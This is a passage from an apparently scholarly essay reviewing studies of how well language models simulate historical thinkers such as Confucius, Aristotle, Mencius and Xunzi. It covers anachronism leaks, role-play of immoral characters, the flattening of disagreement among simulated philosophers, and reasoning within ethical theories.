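Fine-tuning did as well as period training on this measure. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, reached a divergence of 0.002 after further training on about 2,000 passages and their real continuations. But the dating model probably relied on coarse signs of style, so the researchers turned to human readers.

### Why experts could not simply say what was plausible

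For the human test, the researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently before the First World War. One is an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which was then part of Germany. Another is about beri-beri, a vitamin deficiency that writers of the time often attributed to a fungus. A third, from 1913, imagines a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. Other passages differ from modern writing in attitude, such as descriptions of places outside Europe that generalise about race. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the questions and answers at a cost of $29.50, and always tested it on questions it had not seen.

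Three experts then read 120 answers each and decided whether a writer of 1914 could plausibly have written them. They accepted 48 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 64 per cent of GPT-4o's and 80 per cent of the fine-tuned model's.

The experts agreed 79 per cent of the time. That is only moderate agreement, because they called about two answers in three plausible, and two people who did so at random would agree about 56 per cent of the time. The experts could look up what people believed in a particular year, but not how prejudiced a plausible writer of 1914 should sound, since writers then differed in their attitudes. They also had not rated the genuine passages this way, so nobody knows how many of those they would have rejected, which makes it hard to say how good 80 per cent is.

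The researchers therefore switched to an easier question. New experts saw four unlabelled answers, one from each model and one from the period, and tried to pick the authentic one. They chose the genuine passage 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, GPT-4o's 10 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 per cent. If they had guessed, they would have chosen each about 25 per cent of the time. Among choices of either the genuine passage or the fine-tuned model's answer, about 65 per cent were of the genuine passage.

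The fine-tuned model's imitation was fairly convincing for its price, but experts could still often tell the difference. The test does not show whether a fact, a turn of phrase or an attitude gave it away. Up to a fifth of the other answers, depending on the model, contained an obvious clue, such as a remark that something was "not yet known" in 1914, which nobody could have written at the time.

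GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models write much better period prose. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chronologic* that GPT-4o missed the requested date by 79 years on average and GPT-6 Astra by four. They also found that GPT-6 still caricatured the features of old prose that depart from present-day norms.

### What Confucius cannot know

Most tests of later knowledge use questions about things from after the character's time. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) had six models play 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. The historical ones included Shakespeare, Queen Victoria and Confucius.

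The researchers asked about each boundary both directly and indirectly. They might ask directly whether Shakespeare knows what a smartphone is, and the right answer is no. An indirect version would be what he does when his smartphone battery dies, which assumes he has one. The model chose from five answers, and the right one was that he could not answer. Other pairs of questions concerned later people and fictional characters, such as Beth Harmon, the heroine of the television series *The Queen's Gambit*.

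GPT-5.5 got 86.9 per cent of the direct questions right but only 45.2 per cent of the indirect ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94.0 and 64.4 per cent. So both models often denied knowing something and then answered a question about it. The last two columns of the table show how often this happened for each type of question.

| Model | Direct questions right | Indirect questions right | Denied knowing a later person or character, then answered | Denied knowing a modern thing, then answered |
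|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 87.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 55.6% | 6.8% |

The two newer models scored poorly overall almost entirely because of questions about named people and characters. On questions about modern things such as smartphones, GPT-5.5 made this mistake in only 4.5 per cent of cases and Gemini in 6.8 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the older GPT-4o.

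The wording of the test may explain part of the difference. The instructions told the model to select the correct answer and also to choose the one its character would most likely give, and these can conflict. Shakespeare could not have known that the custodian of Beth Harmon's orphanage taught her to play chess, though that is the correct answer. A model that picks the custodian may be following the first instruction over the second. In any case, few people will ask a simulated Confucius about a film star, so the figures for modern things are a better guide to how he would perform in ordinary use.

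Recognising an anachronism is the easier part of the task. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked models whether particular US presidents could have been connected with particular events. The models were more than 90 per cent accurate and made more mistakes only when they had to compare several overlapping lifetimes.

Han and colleagues also asked GPT-4o the direct question first, in the same conversation, and its score on the indirect questions about people and characters rose from 10.4 to 80.6 per cent. They point out that the model may just have been staying consistent with its previous "no". Even so, anyone building a simulated thinker could use this method.

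### Characters who outlive themselves

A person's death sets an exact limit on what they could have known. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. They asked each figure to name US presidents, including those in office during the thirty years before and after the figure's death. A strictly faithful character would answer only up to the year of death.

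None of the models came close. For questions about later years, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, declined 18.7 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6 per cent. The other two, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano, declined less than 3 per cent of the time. Llama often said that it didn't know and then answered anyway. Its Marie Curie could not name the forty-sixth president, so she asked her husband, who told her it was Joe Biden. (Pierre Curie died in 1906.)

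To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from Llama's internal activity whether a person was dead. The classifiers were right almost every time when the prompt asked for information about the person, but only about 85 per cent of the time when the model was playing that person. They also did worse for years close to the death. This fits the models' behaviour, since Llama and Claude became gradually more likely to decline to answer after a character's death.

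Playing a role also made the models worse at dating things in general. Llama's accuracy on the release years of artworks fell from 85.0 to 38.6 per cent.

A stricter prompt helped by stating the year of death and telling the model to compare it with the year in the question. Llama then declined 75.5 percentage points more of the questions about later years, but its accuracy on those it answered fell by another 6.5 points. Three of the four models were small and all four are now old, so current models may do better, as the newer models in *CHARM* did with smartphones.

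Bai and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want a character who knows about the present, which would be closer to Rorty's educated Aristotle. But a character who knows some later facts and denies others, depending on how the user phrases the question, is neither the historical person nor an updated version of him or her.

### Knowledge that influences an answer without appearing in it

Moral questions rarely mention the things a historical character should not know about, as a question about a smartphone does. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested how much this difference matters by telling models to answer as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date.

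*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether models could follow an instruction to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. It reports average success rates of 82.5 per cent for direct questions about changed facts and 70.0 per cent for words whose meanings had changed, such as "TikTok", which once meant only the sound of a clock. The rate was 19.2 per cent when a later event affected the answer but the question did not mention it. For example, a model that knows nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it cannot know about the pandemic that delayed them. Most answers to such questions did not change when the instruction set an earlier date. Models trained to reason at length did much better, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time.

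Telling an ordinary model to think step by step can make it worse at keeping later knowledge out. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that this instruction cut GPT-4o's success on a selection of the same questions from 50.5 to 25.1 per cent, perhaps because the written reasoning introduced later events. Success rose to 66.4 per cent when the model first restated its date limit in a sentence and then recalled a relevant fact from before that date. The same two steps also reduced leaks, without stopping them, on a separate set of questions about 900 historical events, where a larger Llama model's success rose from 72.0 to 89.5 per cent.

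Later knowledge may be easier to keep out when a model simulates ancient thinkers. With a plain instruction, the Llama model did slightly better when the date limit fell nine years before an event than when it fell in the same year. If that trend continues over centuries, a model should keep the printing press out of Aristotle's Athens more easily than it keeps out events from just after a recent date limit. But none of these tests used an ancient date limit.

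Aristotle's defence of slavery shows how a modern fact could affect a model's moral reasoning without being mentioned. In the *Politics*, he remarks that if shuttles could weave by themselves, which he assumes they do not, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves. A model that knows about power looms could treat the condition as met and conclude that Aristotle would give up slavery. Aristotle might well accept that argument if he learned about power looms, but the historical Aristotle could not have made it. A test that only checked the reply for modern inventions would miss the error if the reply never mentioned the looms.

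A background assumption can be even harder to notice. In *Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026), six models read German weather reports from 1500 to 2000 and estimated how warm or cold each month had been for its place and time. All six erred towards warmth in the later reports, and the bias grew by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century on a scale from −3 to +3. When the researchers removed explicit dates and retested four of the models, the bias barely changed. They suspect that the models assume the world has warmed.

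That explanation is plausible but not certain. The effect was small, the models erred towards cold in reports from before 1800, and they could still have inferred roughly when a report was written from its old spelling. If Creanga and Dinu are right, though, a present-day belief influenced hundreds of the models' estimates, none of which would look anachronistic on its own.

### Characters whose values the Assistant rejects

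No comparable experiment has measured a present-day model's fidelity to the ethics of an ancient thinker. The closest evidence comes from *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well models play fictional characters of different moral quality. Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters, mostly from novels, divided equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each model received a description of the character, a scene, and instructions to perform as an expert actor. Another language model then marked every inconsistency between the performance and the character's traits.

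The models' average fidelity in playing characters fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models struggled with selfishness almost as much as with malice. Skill in ordinary conversation did not predict skill at playing villains. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of a popular chatbot ranking but came sixteenth of eighteen at playing villains.

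The models did not always make villains nicer. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned their battle of wits into a shouting match. A simulated Aristotle could fail in a similar way, by apologising for slavery or by defending it with crude contempt. Either reply would leave out his argument about reason and rule.

Yi and colleagues attribute models' poor portrayal of villains to training that rewards honesty and helpfulness, since hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness were among the villainous traits that models played worst. But in their results, loyal paragons received an average penalty of 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists at 3.42, although loyalty hardly conflicts with what developers want from an assistant. Villains may also be harder to write for a reason unrelated to values: a convincing schemer has to conceal a plan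 while carrying it out.

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about the cause. The researchers wrote detailed profiles for 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and had five open models play them. There was little consistent difference in scores between famous and newly invented characters, but immoral characters scored lower than moral ones in every model. Rewriting a moral character's profile to make the character immoral lowered the score sharply. Reversing only a value-related part of the profile, such as the character's motivations, lowered it about half as much.

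They also compared a model before and after preference training, and found that it told better stories afterwards but kept less closely to its immoral characters. Moral sessions (in which at most one of three characters was immoral) scored on average 4.53 points higher than immoral ones before the training and 7.63 points higher after it. Fidelity to the character rose slightly in moral sessions, from 15.88 to 16.67, but fell from 13.44 to 7.01 in immoral ones. The overall average for immoral sessions still rose, from 15.37 to 17.79, because they improved on the other two measures, how human the characters seemed and how good the story was.

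This is the best evidence so far that value training makes a model worse at portraying characters whose values the training discourages. GPT-4o, which scored both versions, may be biased against villains, but a constant bias would not explain why the gap grew. A gap also existed before preference training, so that stage cannot be the only cause.

The result's implications for historical thinkers are less clear. Unlike a cartoon villain, Aristotle believed that his account of slavery was true and that his great-souled man was admirable. A model might voice a sincere argument more readily than malice, particularly if the user is plainly asking about history. But preference training may discourage a calm defence of slavery more strongly than a cartoon villain's threats, because the defence is more persuasive. Neither study tested these possibilities.

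### Where modern values come from

Two recent projects on historical language suggest that a model's modern values have sources other than preference training, so skipping that training may not be enough to produce a faithful Aristotle. *TimeCapsule* (2026) compares word associations in a model of nineteenth-century writing with those in a modern model. In a map of fifty terms, "progress" was close to "conquest", "empire" and "missionary" in the nineteenth-century model, but close to "improvement", "invention" and "machine" in the modern one.

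*TimeCapsule* uses this example in arguing that safety training can hide the prejudices historians want to study. But the modern model belongs to the BERT family, an older type that does not normally go through preference training, so the difference in its associations probably comes from the texts it learned from. The example is also more an illustration than a measurement, because maps of this kind reduce many dimensions to two and can distort distances.

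*HALTT* (2026), which traces hateful vocabulary over time, does not let a language model classify the words on its own, partly because of the computing time and partly because models tend to assume that a term that is offensive only today was always an insult. The paper attributes this tendency to recent training text and modern moderation policies.

Ethical terms can change in the same way. "Obedience" and "pride" have different associations now than they did when Legge translated the *Analects* in the Victorian era, and a model that reads his translation with present-day associations could misjudge what Confucius is praising.

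Tests of facts and prose do not detect errors in moral reasoning. A simulated Confucius could show no knowledge of the smartphones and film stars in *CHARM*, and write well enough to mislead a specialist, but still tell the son of a sheep thief that justice requires him to testify against his father. That advice is wrong for Confucius, but it does not depend on any modern fact. Nor is the conclusion anachronistic, since rulers in ancient China also wanted sons to testify, and Upright Gong did so.

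Researchers could look for the source of such an answer by repeating Jun and colleagues' comparison of models before and after preference training, this time with questions about Gong or natural slavery. If a model gave the modern answer even before preference training, the texts it had learned from would be the more likely cause, and changing the Assistant's rules would not fix it. If the modern answer appeared only afterwards, an earlier version of the model might simulate Aristotle more faithfully, although a company would have good reasons not to offer that version to the public.

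## Do simulated thinkers disagree as much as real ones?

A model could answer the question about the stolen sheep exactly as Confucius did and still misrepresent Confucianism if all the Confucians it played agreed with one another. If MacIntyre is right that a tradition is an extended argument, a simulation has to reproduce both the argument and its best-known conclusions. Several experiments have measured how much of a group's disagreement models reproduce when they speak for it, but none used a historical school.

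### Quarrels within and between schools

Mencius thought human nature is good, because everyone is born with the sprouts of virtue. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, wrote an essay attacking him by name. Xunzi argued that people are born greedy and envious and would fight if they followed their natural tendencies. He thought they become good only through deliberate effort, with the help of teachers and the rituals that ancient sages devised, much as crooked wood becomes straight only after a craftsman steams and presses it.

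Mencius and Xunzi both revered Confucius and thought that anyone could become a sage, but they would probably advise the parent of a selfish child differently. Mencius would suggest looking for occasions when the child already feels sympathy and helping him extend it to other people. Xunzi would suggest starting with training in ritual, even if the child doesn't yet have the feelings it expresses.

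A later Confucian, Yang Xiong (53 BCE–18 CE), held that human nature is a mixture of good and bad. A model asked for "the Confucian view" could give his answer every time, and each reply would match what a Confucian taught. The model would still fail to simulate the tradition, because the user would never learn that Mencius and Xunzi held opposite views or why.

The Stoics and the Aristotelians disagreed about whether *eudaimonia* requires external goods, and also about how deep their differences went. In Cicero's *On Ends*, Cato, who speaks for the Stoics, rejects the claim of the sceptic Carneades that the two schools differed only in their terms. A model's answer that both schools "basically agree" repeats the position that Cato rejects. The Aristotelians also disagreed among themselves. Cicero complains that Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor as head of the school, gave fortune too much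 power over a good person's happiness.

### How an average can hide a dispute

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, measure disagreement as the variance of a group's answers, which is the average squared distance from the group's mean. They score rejecting a view as 0, leaning against it as 0.25, being agnostic as 0.5, leaning towards it as 0.75 and accepting it as 1.

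Suppose we ask eight Confucians whether human nature is good. Four follow Mencius and say yes, and four follow Xunzi and say no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the mean is 0.5, and the variance is 0.25 because every answer is 0.5 away from the mean.

A model then plays eight Confucians. Four are agnostic, two lean towards the view and two lean against it. The mean is again 0.5, but four answers are at the mean and the other four are only 0.25 away, so the variance is 4 × 0.0625 ÷ 8, or about 0.03, an eighth of the earlier figure. A researcher who compared only the means would report a perfect match, although none of the simulated Confucians holds the position of either Mencius or Xunzi.

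### 277 philosophers and their simulated counterparts

Shi and Haupt collected the public profiles of 277 professional philosophers and their answers to the PhilPapers Survey. The survey's 100 questions cover most of philosophy, from whether God exists to whether capital punishment is permissible. Each model received a profile listing a philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, but not the philosopher's views, and answered the survey as that person. The researchers tested six models and a fine-tuned copy of one of them.

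The table also gives the strongest correlation found between any item in the philosophers' backgrounds and any philosophical view. A correlation of 1 would mean the background item predicted the view perfectly.

| Who answered | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between background and view |
|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
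| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

The philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the models. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which preserved the most variance, gave the same answer for every philosopher on ten questions. On their project page, Shi and Haupt use a different method to choose which answer option to count, and find that the philosophers' variance was 1.8 to 3.6 times that of the models. The models' answers varied less under both methods, though the size of the difference depended on the method.

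The simulated philosophers also disagreed along fewer dimensions. Shi and Haupt found that the six dimensions that best summarised the differences between people's answers explained 22.4 per cent of the variation among the real philosophers and 28 to 34 per cent among the simulated ones.

Part of the problem was that the models treated specialists in a subject as if they all thought alike. Some specialists do largely agree. In the full 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, 77.8 per cent of specialists in philosophy of religion favoured theism, 60.8 percentage points more than among other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this association. But the models exaggerated weaker tendencies. Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason in the same survey, while the average difference in the models' answers was 68.9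 points.

Shi and Haupt list this effect as possibly false because it hardly appeared among their 277 philosophers. But fewer than five of those philosophers were relevant specialists, so the larger survey is a better guide. It suggests that the models exaggerated a real tendency.

On the biological view of personal identity, someone remains the same person for as long as the same living organism survives. The full survey found no significant link between this view and specialising in philosophy of biology, yet four models made such specialists more likely to hold it, by 43 points on average. The models may have associated the two simply because both names refer to biology. A model told to play "a Stoic" could make the same mistake and give every Stoic whatever opinion present-day readers associate with the word.

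### What fine-tuning repaired

Shi and Haupt tried to correct Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation. In each pair of answers, the preferred one came from a real philosopher in the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, and the other was its opposite. They used 3,434 examples from 226 philosophers.

Real philosophers' views on different questions are linked. For instance, physicalists, who think the mind is physical, are more likely to be atheists. After the training, the overall pattern of strong and weak links in Llama's answers was much closer to the human one, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them fell from 0.155 to 0.062. The model was still poor at matching the links between particular pairs of questions, and its correlation with the human data on these links rose only from 0.064 to 0.083.

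The training also made the simulated philosophers agree more. Llama's variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and the number of questions on which it gave every simulated philosopher the same answer rose from seven to fifteen. Shi and Haupt suggest that they may have used too few examples, or that this kind of training teaches a model one "correct" position per question. The 2009 data also lacked the philosophers' backgrounds, so the model had little chance to learn which kinds of philosopher held which views. Anyone who fine-tuned a model on a mixture of Confucian texts without identifying who wrote each one might have the same problem.

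### How much of the loss comes from the method?

The experiment's settings may make the models look worse than they are. Shi and Haupt set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, to zero, so each model gave its most probable answer for each profile. Even a model whose probabilities exactly matched the split among philosophers could then fail to reproduce their disagreement.

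Suppose 60 per cent of the specialists in some subject accept a view and 40 per cent of other philosophers do. A model that always gives the likeliest answer will have every specialist accept the view and everyone else reject it. People within each group no longer disagree, and the difference between the groups grows from 20 points to 100. Statisticians separate the two kinds of difference with this formula:

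total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' means

If the two groups are the same size, the real philosophers' total is 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25, and the model's is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The totals are equal, but the real philosophers disagree mostly within each group, while the model's simulated groups are each unanimous and disagree only with each other. A test of simulated Stoics and Aristotelians should therefore measure disagreement within each school separately.

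The temperature setting could explain much of the exaggeration about ancient philosophy. It is a weaker explanation for the false link with philosophy of biology, because the full survey found no clear difference there to exaggerate.

The human data also have gaps, since the philosophers answered only 19 per cent of the questions, often those in their own fields. If they skipped questions on which they had no firm opinion, the recorded answers would be more divided than a complete set. About three-quarters of the philosophers were North American, compared with half in the full survey.

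The simulated thinkers were also all living people, and the models had information only about their careers. A career is weak evidence of whether someone believes in free will, whereas the name "Xunzi" is closely associated with a position on human nature. The experiment is therefore more relevant to asking a model for "a Confucian" or "a Stoic" than for a famous member of either school.

### A study that seems to find the opposite

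*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) reports a more optimistic result. GPT-3.5 answered as each of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. Ratings ran from 0 ("completely wrong") to 100 ("exactly right"). On a typical statement, the simulated group's average rating differed from the real group's by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano came about as close for the physicists.

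Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the model's population closely resembles the human one, but the resemblance is in the averages. Their simulated respondents disagreed less than the real ones, much as Shi and Haupt found. The standard deviation of the ratings was on average 14.7 points larger for the real physicists than for the simulated ones, and 12.2 points larger for the philosophers. The simulated ratings clustered around a middle value, as in the example of the eight Confucians, while the human ratings were either spread across the scale or concentrated near one end.

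The two studies differ mainly in emphasis, but also in method. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera told the model each philosopher's position in the debate, such as structural realism, while Shi and Haupt gave no positions. The simulated philosophers of science were still less divided than the real ones, so a missing position can't be the only reason for lost disagreement. This suggests that labelling simulated Confucians as followers of Mencius or Xunzi would help less than one might hope, at least on questions the label does not settle.

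The simulated physicists and philosophers were also more consistent than the real ones in favouring or opposing realism across the statements. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest, as a provocation, that machines may therefore be better philosophers. In a historical simulation, the extra consistency could be an error. A simulated Aristotle whose views were more consistent than those in Aristotle's books would be an example of what Skinner called the mythology of coherence.

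### Flattened groups and caricatures

Models also understate how much people who are not professional philosophers differ in their answers. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people in the United States from 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. The people wrote answers in their own words to questions on topics such as immigration and life in America. The models' answers were less varied than the people's for nearly every group and measure.

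The researchers also raised GPT-4's temperature, which is relevant to the main doubt about Shi and Haupt's experiment. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's. A low temperature is therefore unlikely to fully explain the lack of variety, though these models date from 2023 and newer ones may respond differently.

Wang and colleagues found that models often described a group as outsiders would. GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, explained its opinion on immigration by mentioning that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. The researchers think this happens because online texts that name a group are often written by outsiders.

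The same could happen to the Stoics, since far more people have written about Stoicism than have written as Stoics. But a model can learn from texts that carry Seneca's name, whereas people writing ordinary web pages rarely state their race or eyesight. The risk is probably greater for Chrysippus, whom we know largely through other people's reports.

Detailed personas do not reliably make simulated people as varied as real ones. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, invented 1,144 people, described each by 26 attributes such as age, politics and hobbies, and had eight models answer a personality questionnaire as each of them. Most models' answers clustered more tightly than those of 2,058 real people, and adding more personas hardly helped. Further training on literary characters cut the share of the human range that one Llama model's personas covered from 47 to 16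 per cent.

The models that followed their instructions most closely also exaggerated the most. When Xiao and colleagues assigned personas either a high or a low level of a trait, these models separated the two groups by more than six standard deviations. Psychologists call a difference of two standard deviations "huge". A simulated Xunzi might become a cynic who sees no good in anyone, although the real Xunzi thought that a person in the street could become a sage.

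*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that prompts that make simulated respondents match the individuals they represent more closely can make the overall distribution of answers less accurate. Improving a simulated Mencius and a simulated Xunzi individually may therefore not produce a realistic distribution of Confucian views.

Xiao and colleagues also gave their personas 131 moral scenarios, but without a human group for comparison. One small model gave nearly every persona the same answer, while another used almost the whole five-point scale. But a persona's politics explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's answers. Varied answers alone therefore don't show that a model is reproducing a disagreement. Mencius and Xunzi disagreed because they held different beliefs about human nature, so two simulated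 Confucians who differ by chance are not reproducing their dispute.

### Famous disputes may survive better

Models reproduce some disagreements more easily than others. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents with people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average about 24 per cent of the human one, but about 70 per cent on homosexuality. The paper suggests that the models identified this as the country's one active moral dispute.

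If that explanation is right, the models may do fairly well on disputes that many writers have discussed. Almost every introduction to Chinese philosophy covers the disagreement between Mencius and Xunzi about human nature, so both sides probably appear many times in a model's training data. The Stoic dispute about whether drunkenness can destroy virtue probably appears much less often. A good result on human nature would then reveal little about how well the model represents disagreements that fewer writers discuss.

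Models can have trouble even with well-documented disputes. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models usually favoured the same side as the experts' consensus but did worse when the experts were divided.

### Putting several thinkers in one conversation

A teacher who gives each thinker to a different company's model may still not restore the disagreement, because the models' own views are similar. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) questioned models from eight developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1, about their ethical principles and five classic dilemmas. The models broadly agreed in emphasising harm, fairness and context, though they differed in how readily they chose and how they weighed rules against outcomes. They were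 answering as themselves, so the result does not show how they would play Xunzi. But if the Assistant's values affect the characters it plays, the views of eight simulated Confucians from eight companies might all shift in the same direction.

Using different models can still help in some conversations. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes groups of personas developing ideas together. Some groups in which members had unequal authority fell into a polite consensus. Assigning the personas to three different models increased the diversity of their ideas by 34 per cent in one such arrangement and 15 per cent in another, but reduced it by 4 per cent in a group of equals. A simulated conversation between Confucius and his disciples has the same kind of unequal authority. The *Analects* shows that the real disciples did not always defer to him, since Zai Wo argued with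 him about mourning.

Classroom discussions can also be designed to encourage agreement. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), Seo, Jang and colleagues had 45 science and engineering undergraduates discuss the ethics of a technology with several GPT-4o personas, each with a different ethical outlook. The system helped the students consider other perspectives and positively influenced their ethical sensitivity. Its discussion stages generally ended by narrowing the group's ideas towards a shared decision, which suits a design team. In a class on Confucianism, however, Mencius and Xunzi might need to still disagree at the end, with the students able to explain why. Even if students learned more, that would not by itself show that the personas had kept to their positions.

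### What a test of Confucian disagreement would count

A tester could ask a model, in many separate conversations, whether a child who has never had a teacher would be kind to a stranger, and tell it to answer as a Confucian of the third century BCE. The temperature should be high enough for the answers to vary. The tester would count how many replies follow Mencius, how many follow Xunzi and how many compromise, and check whether each gives its thinker's reasons. Repeating the question with both men named would show whether the model can give their positions but doesn't do so unprompted.

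The result would be harder to score than Shi and Haupt's, because nobody surveyed the ancient Confucians. The surviving texts don't record how many people took each side, and they overrepresent the writers later generations chose to copy. A tester can reasonably require both recorded positions to appear, but not in any exact proportion.

The right amount of disagreement also depends on the date. After the *Mencius* became a set text for the civil service examinations, few people openly defended Xunzi's view of human nature. If a model simulated twenty examination candidates from 1700 and half of them sided with Xunzi, it would overstate their disagreement on a question that their education had largely settled.

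## Do models reason from a tradition's premises or only name them?

A model that reproduces a tradition's conclusions and disputes may still not argue from its premises. For example, two simulated Confucians could take opposite sides on human nature, as Mencius and Xunzi did, but defend their positions with arguments that neither man would have recognised. Researchers have studied the reasons models give for moral judgements, but mostly with modern ethical theories rather than historical schools.

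### One verdict, two arguments

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model play two panels of six characters who debated how to allocate ventilators. The hospitals in the scenario had 32 ventilators and expected 58 patients to need one. One option allowed doctors to take a ventilator from a patient whose chances had worsened and give it to someone more likely to survive.

In the second debate, two characters rejected this option for different reasons. The Deontologist, whom Zohny based on Kant, objected that it would use the first patient as a means to save another. The Consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, calculated that lost public trust, lawsuits and trauma among staff would outweigh the few extra lives saved.

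Suppose a simulated Kant gave the Consequentialist's reason for refusing. His verdict would be Kantian, and he could quote Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. But if the hospitals could keep such withdrawals secret, trust would survive and nobody would sue, so he would no longer have that reason to refuse. The Deontologist would still object, because the first patient would still lose the ventilator for someone else's sake.

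A model can therefore name a doctrine without reaching the verdict its holders would reach, and it can reach that verdict without using their reasons. Naming the doctrine takes only vocabulary, and a single case can test the verdict. Testing the reasons usually takes a second case where rival arguments lead to different verdicts, such as the loan between two wealthy merchants in the Aristotle example.

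A tester also has to know the philosophy, or they could mistake a faithful simulation of Kant for consequentialist reasoning. Kant argues that a man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it cannot will that everyone do the same, because nobody would then believe promises. This sounds like a prediction of bad results, and John Stuart Mill complained that Kant had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone acting this way. Many Kant scholars reply that Kant was pointing out a contradiction, since the man relies on a practice of promising that would disappear if everyone acted on his principle.

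In the first debate, Zohny's Consequentialist supported withdrawal, estimating that it would save six to nine more people. For the second debate, Zohny replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with the Deontologist and a legal adviser, and the Consequentialist began to assign figures to the harm from litigation and lost trust. Consequentialists should change their minds when they learn of new consequences, but the model gave no source for its figures. Zohny calls the new reasoning "adaptively convenient".

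Zohny also found that the characters reasoned more neatly than real people, who often rely on intuition and mix several approaches to moral questions. The characters' use of a method could also be superficial. The Consequentialist cited quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long and how well people live, without the data and assumptions that a health economist would supply. These are one researcher's observations about two debates with one model. If simulated reasoners are generally this neat, that would be a fault in a simulated Aristotle, because Aristotle warns in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that claims about ethics hold only for the most part.

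### Marking the argument

*MoReBench* (2025), a collection of moral dilemmas with marking criteria by 53 specialists in moral philosophy, includes the closest thing to a test of reasoning within a theory. For a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the specialists reasoned strictly within one of five theories, and the models had to do the same. Another language model checked whether each model's reasoning met each criterion, and the score was roughly the weighted share of criteria met.

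The models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kantian ethics and 64.8 on Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58.0 on Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7 on David Gauthier's theory that morality is a bargain among self-interested people. *MoReBench* suggests this may be because academic writing discusses Kantian and utilitarian ethics more often, or because preference training indirectly favours them.

Scores varied far more between models than between theories. On Aristotelian virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7. Some of that gap may arise because the main results grade the models' thinking traces, the working notes they produce before answering, and only summaries of these were available for many commercial models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports scores for the models' answers to 100 of the ordinary *MoReBench* dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored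 71.9 on these, slightly more than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, so its low virtue ethics score may understate its knowledge of the theory.

Zhu and Lazar think *MoReBench* understates what models can do. They asked models to write marking criteria, as the specialists had done. The lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the specialists had included. Lists from four small models covered 81 to 86 per cent, although the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 54 to 58.

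This result mainly concerns knowing which considerations are relevant, and Zhu and Lazar distinguish that from organising them into an argument. Listing considerations seems to be the easier task, since a model with three billion parameters came within eight points of Claude Opus 4.6. In a larger comparison, the models listed more than two considerations that the specialists had left out for every one that only the specialists listed.

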